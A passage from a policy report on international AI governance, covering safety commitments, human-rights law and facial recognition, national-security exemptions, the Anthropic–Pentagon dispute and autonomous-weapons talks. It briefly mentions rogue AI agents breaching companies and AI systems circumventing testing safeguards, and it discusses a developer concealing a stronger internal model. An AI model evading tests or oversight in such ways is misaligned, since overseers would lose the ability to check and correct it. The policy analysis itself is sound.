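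All five duties share a problem: companies mostly don't owe their detailed information to the foreign countries where people use their models. Under the Seoul commitments, a company can withhold sensitive material from the public if it shares it, "as appropriate", with trusted actors such as its *home government*, which AGORA's copy defines as the government of the country where it is headquartered. Anthropic would therefore report to Washington and Zhipu to Beijing. Kenya has no claim to either company's information, though people there may use both companies' models.

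Copies of the Paris Call differ on whether verification is an urgent priority. The Prime Minister of Canada's copy lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy also list verification. It may have been added late, and the rest of the text contains no procedure for it.

### The network of AI safety institutes

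Governments that cannot compel a foreign company to give them access can at least pool their expertise. Ten governments and official bodies launched a network to do this in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, and Kenya was the only member from Africa. The members described themselves as technical organisations and hoped to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

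After a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network also has a narrower purpose and now concentrates on the science behind evaluation, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). By July 2026 the network still had ten members, and they had produced a document on best practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces.

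In a joint test, several institutes run the same model on the same tasks and compare results. The first exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, which every institute could run for itself. American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in different languages. A 2025 round tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and covered data leaks, fraud and hacking.

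The comparison checks the institutes' testing methods as well as the model. Scores for the same model can differ because one institute allows ten attempts at a task and another allows only one, or because a translator made a question easier than it was in English. A foreign government that wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to rule out such differences first. The work is dull but useful, and it probably survived the change of name because it doesn't require agreement on regulation.

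Joint testing could also help make access more equitable. A country that cannot afford its own laboratory could use the shared methods, and the Paris signatories want the network to make them "accessible to countries across different regions". The Call for Control goes further and asks governments to ensure access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation" in all regions, but neither text specifies who would pay.

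### American, European and Chinese positions

The Trump administration accepts testing as long as it is voluntary and American. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The framework is a limited form of the first duty on the list. Washington rejects giving an outside body a say in testing, which is consistent with Helberg's scepticism about supranational institutions.

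Europeans agree on most of the duties but not on how to enforce them. The EU has put several of them into law. The European Commission, Germany and Spain were also among the first to sign the Call for Control, whose signatories want UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. France and Britain were not among those first signatories but did sign the Paris Call, which proposes no new institution. Britain has put more of its effort into technical work through its own institute and the network. Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said that a UN summit in Barbados in November had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The main message she took from the summit, though, was a general one about human-centred development.

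China has its own AI governance texts. The World Internet Conference lists two versions of a national AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and September 2025, and a Global AI Governance Action Plan from July 2025. It says these texts and China's earlier governance initiative address the risk of losing control of AI. China also has laws on generative AI services and on labelling AI-made content, and it has proposed an international body called the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The conference's account shows which policies Chinese institutions like to present to foreigners, though the conference does not speak for the Chinese government.

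These positions overlap more than the lists of signatories suggest. American officials test for hacking, which the Hiroshima code and the Paris Call also cover. The Paris signatories worry about loss of control, which also appears in the Chinese texts. Labelling of AI-generated content is in Chinese law, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu signed in 2024. One company's signature is weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, but it suggests that the wording was not the obstacle to Chinese agreement.

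The disagreement over institutions is wider, and it does not simply set China against the West. The Chinese proposals and the Call for Control both give the United Nations a central role, which puts them closer to each other than either is to Washington's position, though China did not join the Call. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Paula Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican minister, and Finlay (2026) propose getting around the dispute by having the UN assemble a common baseline from existing texts, including the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. They would also have developers release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. The baseline looks achievable because governments would have to accept little that is new. The thresholds look harder to agree on because governments differ over who should set them and who should see the test results.

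### A stronger model behind closed doors

Suppose a developer publishes reassuring test results for the model it sells, while its own staff use a stronger one that it has not released. The stronger model can be dangerous even without customers, because it may have access to the company's code and computers. The Call for Control already expressed concern about AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and breaking into real-world systems.

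The Seoul commitments cover this model best. They define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which plainly includes it, and they require the company to assess risks throughout a model's life. The thresholds also apply, because the company promised not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks it could not contain. Both the Seoul text and the Hiroshima code call for protecting unreleased weights. In Paris, developers made the only promise in the four texts that explicitly mentions internal use, which is to be able to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use".

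The duties to disclose an internal model are much weaker. Under the Hiroshima code, companies should publish reports on "new significant releases", which excludes internal models. The Call for Control demands "pre-deployment" testing but does not specify whether use by a company's own staff counts as deployment. The Paris signatories promised to disclose "model capabilities" but did not say for which models. The EU's binding rules are stricter. Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts some models used only for internal processes, but not models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones.

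Under the four international texts alone, the developer could publish its good results and say nothing about the stronger model without breaking any reporting duty, as long as nothing went wrong. A foreign government would have to learn of the model from the home government, an incident or an employee. The governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels that whistleblowers could use without fear of retaliation. But the United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign, so an employee in California who contacted one of those channels would still depend on American law for protection.

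## What human-rights norms require of AI

The safety duties in the Seoul and Paris texts address the danger that AI systems will fail, escape control or help someone build a weapon. A human-rights norm protects a person's claim against a state or company, and a government can violate it with a system that works as designed.

Nikolay Glukhin demonstrated alone on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist, and Russian police found pictures of him on Telegram. By his account, they used facial recognition to identify him from screenshots, gathered footage from station cameras, and several days later used live facial recognition to find and arrest him. The software had found the right man, so the arrest would have counted as a success in an accuracy test, but in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his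 rights to private life and free expression.

A developer can reasonably defend a model's safety by showing that it rarely misbehaves, but this is not a defense against a human-rights claim. Rights belong to individuals, so a person can challenge a single decision even if the system treats most other people well.

### Five rights and their sources

Almost all of these obligations are older than modern AI. They come mainly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 UN treaty with more than 170 parties, and the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which binds the Council of Europe's members. For privacy, for example, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report by the UN human-rights office (OHCHR), starts from Article 17 of the ICCPR and Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table lists the rights AI most often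 affects.

| Right | Main treaty sources | How AI can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | ICCPR 17; ECHR 8 | Cameras take biometric data from everyone who walks past |
| Non-discrimination | ICCPR 2 and 26; ECHR 14 | A hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men |
| Expression and assembly | ICCPR 19 and 21; ECHR 10 and 11 | People avoid a protest because cameras could identify them |
| Fair process | ICCPR 14; ECHR 6 | A judge relies on a risk score that the defendant cannot examine |
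| Remedy | ICCPR 2(3); ECHR 13 | Software stops a family's benefits and no official can correct the mistake |

The right to a remedy helps protect other human rights, and AI makes it harder to exercise. A rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision, let alone that it treats women worse. The equality committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

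### The three-part test

Some rights are absolute. No government may torture anyone, whatever the reason. Privacy, expression and assembly are *qualified* rights, which a government may limit if it passes a test with three parts:

1. **Legality.** The limit has a basis in law that people can find and understand. The law must also be clear enough to prevent officials from acting on a whim.
2. **Necessity.** The limit serves a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and meets what European judges call a "pressing social need". Convenience is not enough.
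3. **Proportionality.** The harm to people's rights is not excessive compared with the benefit, and no gentler method would work about as well.

Courts differ in how they divide the last two parts, but they generally consider legality first. If the law is too vague, the government has violated the right and the judges need not weigh the benefits.

### One suspect in a crowd

Suppose police in London want to arrest a man for a stabbing, and an informant tells them he will pass through a certain railway station on Saturday afternoon. They set up a camera there and load his photograph into facial recognition software. The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers, compares it with the set made from his photograph, and alerts an officer if the two are similar enough. Some 50,000 people walk past, and the police have reason to suspect almost none of them.

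The deployment would probably pass the legality test. The Metropolitan Police's published policy allows live facial recognition in three situations, including when officers have specific intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place. The High Court upheld the policy in April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The claimants had argued that it let officers put cameras in almost any busy part of London. The judges disagreed because the policy limits who may go on a watchlist, where cameras may go and who can authorise them. In 2020, the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police in the *Bridges* case, partly because that force's rules left too much to officers on who could go on a watchlist and where cameras could go.

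The claimants did not challenge the policy's necessity or proportionality, so the judgment does not settle whether any particular use of the cameras is justified. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) criticises this narrow framing for leaving significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

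Whether facial recognition is necessary depends on the crime and the alternatives. Police have a pressing need for it when they are looking for a violent man, unless they know where he lives and could arrest him at home. Glukhin had demonstrated peacefully, and the European Court of Human Rights found no such need in his case. The legal scholar Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, points out that the court did not rule out facial recognition altogether. It did demand detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live use.

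Proportionality is the hardest part, and it depends heavily on the length of the watchlist. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100 million comparisons, checking 50,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 faces takes 500 million comparisons and produces about five false alerts. If the watchlist contains only the suspect's face, checking the same crowd takes 50,000 comparisons, and the police could expect one false alert in 2,000 such operations.

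Real errors are less random than this. Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants, was returning through London Bridge in February 2024 when the system matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. The officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. A human check is a weak safeguard if officers keep questioning someone they doubt is the right person.

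A shorter watchlist does not protect the privacy of the other 49,999 people, because the camera still scans their faces. Other safeguards reduce that intrusion. In London, the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match and blurs their faces on the officers' screens, according to the High Court of Justice's press summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Police can also limit the operation to the hour when they expect the suspect.

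The operation probably passes all three parts because the intelligence is recent, the crime is serious, the list contains one face and deletion is prompt. It would be much harder to justify if the police added thousands of minor offenders to the list because the camera was already there, or moved the camera to the entrance of a political rally. The EU's AI Act strikes a similar balance. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that include finding suspects in listed serious crimes, and normally requires a court or independent authority to approve each use in advance. In London, senior police officers give the approval.

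### Resolution 78/265

The text with the widest support is UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). According to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024), the United States proposed it, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024.

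The resolution's main human-rights provision is paragraph 5, in which governments call on one another to give up any AI system that cannot be operated in compliance with international human-rights law or that poses undue risks to people's rights. They also reaffirm that people have the same rights online as offline. The wording is strong, but the resolution is not binding, excludes military AI, and gives no examples of systems that cannot be operated lawfully. No official or court is responsible for identifying them. Russia could therefore join the consensus eight months after losing the *Glukhin* case without giving up any cameras.

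Much more of the resolution concerns development. Paragraph 4 alone lists seven ways to help developing countries, including funding, computing resources and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". That balance helps explain why so many governments supported it.

### The Council of Europe convention

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* will be binding on the states that ratify it, once it enters into force. Each government will have to:

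- keep its use of AI consistent with its human-rights obligations, including those on equality and privacy;
- give people enough information to contest decisions that AI made or substantially influenced, and an authority to complain to;
- assess and reduce risks to human rights throughout a system's life, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with those rights;
- set up independent oversight, and report to the other parties within two years and periodically after that.

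The convention leaves the details to each country. It exempts national security activities and most research on systems not yet available for use, so it may not cover a frontier model still in development. It creates no new court, and governments are to settle disputes with one another by negotiation. A person whose complaint fails in their own country would have to rely on an older treaty such as the European Convention on Human Rights.

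The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but less strictly to other companies. For those, a government must "address risks and impacts", but can choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, so postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems also delays part of what the EU has promised under the convention. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) criticises this freedom to choose as a gap in protection. Without it, governments with very different views on regulation would probably not have signed.

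Albania became the 21st signatory of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen of the signatories are Council members. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. As of October 2026, only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

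The convention was therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council member states, and the EU does not count as a member state. Even if the four missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the waiting period would delay entry into force until 1 April 2027.

### What companies owe

Human-rights treaties bind states, so a company that violates someone's privacy does not itself break the ICCPR. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address this problem without creating new law. Under them, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect rights even where local law is weak, and victims should have access to a remedy.

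A company meets its responsibility mainly through *human rights due diligence*. It looks for ways its business could harm people, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked, and reports publicly. For a company that sells facial recognition, this means asking which police forces will use it and against whom. The company could refuse some customers, or insist on contracts that let it cut off a force that tracks protesters. If the company has helped cause harm, it should help put it right.

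Buyers have responsibilities too, and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights stresses that these cover AI systems that someone else developed. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had failed in its equality duty because it had not checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the court held that this did not excuse the force.

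The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies, assessed 200 technology companies and found that 77 had published AI principles, but only 41 of those included respect for human rights. *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), from the think tank Research ICT Africa, reports that the OECD argued at a UN panel in Geneva in July 2026 that companies already have the framework they need and that the problem is enforcement. Research ICT Africa complains that due diligence becomes a compliance exercise that companies finish before the product reaches the country where people will use it.

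A June 2026 report by the UN human-rights office argues that states, too, have a legal obligation of due diligence, as García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*. Researchers have documented algorithmic bias so thoroughly that a government can no longer claim not to know about it. If a government cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks of a system for policing or welfare, it may have to do without the system. The office also wants public registers of the AI that governments use, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. García Salamanca notes as a weakness that the report proposes no way to enforce any of this against an unwilling state.

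### Do the same rights bind every government?

Resolution 78/265 obscures an old dispute without settling it, and both sides can quote the text. Paragraph 5 applies human rights to AI everywhere, while paragraph 6 refers to governments' "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches".

The UN human-rights office and most European governments hold that rights are universal. Their best argument is that a right protects people from their own government, so it would be worthless if that government could opt out. At a UN conference in Vienna in 1993, 171 states, including China, declared that all human rights are universal and that every state must protect them, whatever its political system.

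The best reply is that agreeing on a right does not settle what that right requires of a camera network or a language model, and that rich countries have mostly answered that question by themselves. For example, the preamble to the Council of Europe's AI convention calls for a "globally applicable" framework, but no African government took part in the negotiations. An African government that wants to join now has to wait until the convention is in force, and then needs an invitation approved by every party. China also signed the ICCPR in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it is not a party to that treaty.

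China and some developing states start instead from sovereignty and the right to development. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that those who supply AI to other countries should respect their sovereignty and laws. The UN General Assembly recognised a right to development in 1986, by 146 votes to one, with the United States against. The best argument for this view is practical. A country with few doctors may reasonably accept a diagnostic tool with imperfect privacy protection, because the alternative for many patients is no diagnosis, and a European regulator who advises the country to wait does not bear the consequences.

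But the three-part test already allows for that choice. Health is a legitimate aim, and the lack of doctors counts in favour of the tool when a court weighs proportionality. The government still cannot skip the test, for instance by passing the patients' records to the police. The Vienna declaration states that development helps people to enjoy their rights, but a lack of it does not justify taking those rights away. Governments also don't speak for everyone in their countries. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum calls for stronger regulation, transparency and accountability* describes how a coalition of civil-society groups from across the Global South asked the UN for robust regulation and algorithmic transparency.

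The sovereignty argument is therefore fairly strong on how to regulate AI, how fast to adopt it and who should write the international texts, but it is a weak reason to excuse a government from justifying itself to the people it uses AI to monitor or judge.

### The rights Washington now promotes

The United States used to be a leading advocate of universality, at least in principle. Since 2025 it has promoted a shorter list of rights and pressed some countries harder than others. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, the White House singles out free speech, freedom of religion and conscience, and the right to choose one's government. It promises to oppose restrictions on these freedoms in Europe and other democracies, particularly among allies. It also says it will end what it considers misguided lecturing of the Gulf monarchies about their form of government. The United States will therefore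 probably criticize Germany more for regulating online speech than it criticizes Saudi Arabia for jailing people over it.

The State Department's annual *Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* changed in the same direction. Earlier editions had separate sections on interference with privacy, denial of a fair public trial, and discrimination. The edition published in August 2025 dropped all three but kept a section on press freedom, and its chapter on Britain criticised serious restrictions on expression. Expression is the only one of the five rights in the table above that the reports clearly still cover as they did before.

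For AI, the change is clearest in how bias is defined. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework, which companies abroad also use. An executive order of the same month, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. In these documents, bias mainly means a political slant, whereas the concern in the human-rights treaties is a model that treats a person worse because of race or sex.

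The United States has also left some of the forums where governments negotiate these questions. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations, among them the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that had issued joint statements on AI and human rights. Biden's signature on the Council of Europe convention still stands, but ratification looks very unlikely under Trump because the convention would commit the United States to measures on equality, "including gender equality", in the use of AI.

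## Misuse of AI by national security agencies

Nikolay Glukhin could take Russia to court because he worked out how the Moscow police had found him. People whom an intelligence agency watches rarely learn enough to do the same. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a foreign-surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their calls, which almost nobody could have done because the targets were secret.

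Secrecy makes AI norms hardest to apply in national security agencies. Journalists and foreign diplomats cannot see into classified networks, and often suppliers cannot either. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, but the company cannot directly see what the Pentagon does with them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Congress can request information, though Trump has made that harder. A Crowell & Moring alert published alongside the firm's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes an order of 20 November 2026 that requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their government work, and to withhold communications that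 the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged.

Governments have also written these agencies out of the main texts, including the two European ones that go beyond soft law.

### What the European texts exempt

Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a government need not apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still be consistent with international law, "including international human rights law obligations", and respect democratic institutions. The convention sets no such condition for the armed forces, stating that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The Council's founding statute of 1949 had already excluded defence from the Council's remit.

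The condition is sound in principle but hard to enforce. Each government decides, at least at first, what its national security interests are. A government could say that monitoring a protest movement is a matter of national security, and the convention has no court to hear a complaint.

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act instead bases its exemption on a system's purpose. The Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so the exemption also covers private contractors. The EU had little choice about part of the exemption, since its founding treaty leaves national security to each member state.

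The EU AI Act's national security exemption applies to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-analysis program to an intelligence service and a city police force, the company must meet the Act's requirements, according to Recital 24, because policing is not an exempt purpose. The Act still does not restrict the intelligence service's use of the program. If the service lends its own exempt system to the police, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

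Older law still covers the exempt activities. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exception for intelligence agencies. National security is a legitimate aim for limiting privacy, but an agency must still pass the three-part test. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain could intercept communications in bulk, but found that its system violated the rights to privacy and free expression. One fault was that no independent body authorised the warrants. Another was that ministers approved them without knowing what kinds of search terms analysts would use. The same problem arises if an AI model chooses what to flag.

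The ICCPR also binds its parties' intelligence agencies, although the United States has long argued that the treaty does not apply to its actions abroad. Armies must follow the law of armed conflict whether or not they use AI, and most states have accepted a duty to review the legality of new weapons before using them.

The exemptions mainly remove the risk assessments, documentation and independent oversight that might catch an abuse before it happens. Victims keep the underlying right, but they have to discover a violation before they can challenge it.

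### American rules before and after June 2026

For a while the United States was an exception, because the Biden White House issued AI rules specifically for these agencies. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), the companion to NSM-25, banned any use of AI that broke "domestic or international law obligations" and listed nine specific prohibited uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. They also could not remove humans from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

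A longer list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue with safeguards. Take an agency that wants software to flag possible terrorists among visa applicants. Under the framework, it would have had to:

1. write down the purpose, the expected benefit and the ways the system could fail;
2. test it in realistic conditions, and as far as practicable have someone outside the development team evaluate it;
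3. look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups;
4. train the operators and name the people accountable for decisions;
5. drop the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.

The agency's chief AI officer could waive these steps for up to a year at a time, including when they would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This loophole was wide, but the officer had to report each waiver to the White House within three days, and some department heads had to publish the number of waivers every year.

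In NSPM-11, the White House instead relies on the chain of command, making commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI use lawful "at every level of command". The table compares the two documents.

| | Framework, 2024 | NSPM-11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | nine, listed individually | censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Risky but permitted uses | specific steps before use | testing and security measures, with details left to later guidance |
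| International law | agencies must obey it | no mention |
| One-year waivers | for skipping a safeguard | for keeping a contract with a company that repeatedly acts against the policy |
| Public reporting on agencies' use | yearly count of waivers; lists of categories that agencies add | none required in the memorandum itself |

The 2024 rules protected foreigners less than they appeared to. The ban on tracking people for exercising their rights covered rights under American law, which gives foreigners abroad little protection. Several high-impact categories applied only inside the United States, only to "U.S. persons", or only to immigration. Foreigners abroad had to rely mainly on the general ban on breaking international law, and NSPM-11 contains no such ban.

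### Continuity or removed safeguards

In his assessment with Nguyen, Horowitz argues that there is continuity because both presidents wanted humans to stay responsible for military AI, which experts from both parties have recommended for years. He also considers it common sense to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and says officials had expected this anyway. EPIC instead compares the instructions given to agencies. It says Biden's framework told them which uses to avoid and what to do about the others, whereas NSPM-11 tells them to respect people's rights without explaining how.

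EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since the Constitution and American privacy law protect many noncitizens too. A president cannot cancel those protections with a memorandum, and the ban on unlawful surveillance is not limited to citizens. But an analyst who reads the text quickly may conclude that the privacy protections don't cover green-card holders.

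Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads NSPM-11 as adding restraints. He compares it with Trump's own hands-off policy of 2025, while EPIC compares it with Biden's framework, so both can be right about the direction of change.

Trump gave officials until 3 September 2026 to write a new policy for AI in national security systems and told them to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which still require testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI. If the new policy copies those requirements, Horowitz's reading will look more plausible. But Trump rescinded the old rules immediately instead of keeping them in force during the 90 days he allowed for writing new ones, which casts doubt on how much the safeguards mattered to him. Biden's framework had also hardly been tried. Agencies did not have to start following its rules for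 high-impact AI until 22 April 2025, three months after Trump took office.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic provides one of the few public views of how national security agencies use AI. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

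The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the use of Claude for autonomous killing and mass surveillance. The company considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing, an objection that could disappear as models improve. It objected to mass surveillance because existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, a problem that more capable models make worse.

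On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense), gave Anthropic three days to accept his department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

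Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts ruled differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which is inconsistent with treating the company as a suspected saboteur.

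In April, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

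Katsas's fear could still be justified even though Lin found that Anthropic has no back door into deployed models, because a company could train the next version to refuse. But a buyer can test a new version before installing it, so this seems a weak reason to treat a supplier as a security threat. It would justify choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*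 that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

### Who draws the line

Nguyen identifies four candidates for deciding what the government may do with a model: the developer, the executive branch, the courts and Congress.

The government has a strong argument against the developer. Voters did not choose Amodei, and an army cannot make plans that depend on a supplier's moral judgments. The government can also easily get around a company's limits. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no supplier can disable a system or prevent its use.

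"All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the customer is the government, which writes some of the law. No American statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The main restraint is Directive 3000.09, which the secretary of war can rewrite and Trump told him to update. Surveillance law also has gaps. American intelligence agencies buy data from commercial brokers, including location data that they might need a warrant to collect themselves. A few analysts could never read all of it, but a language model could use it to compile a file on each person in a city.

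Nguyen would give the decision to Congress, which seems the best of the four options. A statute would bind every supplier and survive a change of president, but it would probably do little to protect people abroad. Anthropic's surveillance limit also did little for them, because it covered Americans and the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence.

### Military declarations

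Governments have negotiated separate norms for armies, almost none of them legally binding. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it and be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly. It also calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not, and it does not provide for inspections. Biden's 2024 framework required American forces to follow the declaration, and NSPM-11 removed that requirement without mentioning the declaration.

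The Netherlands and South Korea started a broader series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, supported the first call to action in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to Reuters, and the United States and China did not.

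Despite the rivalry between the United States and China, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on one military norm, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They were probably able to agree because neither had to give up anything he wanted.

### Autonomous weapons

The campaign for a binding treaty concerns weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most governments support talks, as shown by their votes on autonomous weapons resolutions in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee.

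| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | for |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | for |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | against |

These resolutions do not ban anything. The detailed talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision the other 127 support. Experts had until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described the review conference of 16–20 November as a discussion of what could form the basis of that agreement.

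Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the UN arms conference, which ran into Saturday morning and ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to American and Russian opposition. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its content and legal status open. The result was minimal, as Ziegler (2026) says in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Three days later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, again called for urgent negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up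 guardrails for AI* (2026).

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The campaign against land mines took this route in 1996, after the convention had produced only weak restrictions, and won a treaty banning them the following year. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States would leave out two of the armies it most needs to restrain, but it could still make it harder for other countries to buy such weapons and justify them.

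### The consistency argument

Critics of the exemptions often argue that a government cannot persuade others to accept limits that it refuses for itself. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Norms on security agencies' use of AI spread partly by example.
2. The governments that promote these norms exempt their own agencies.
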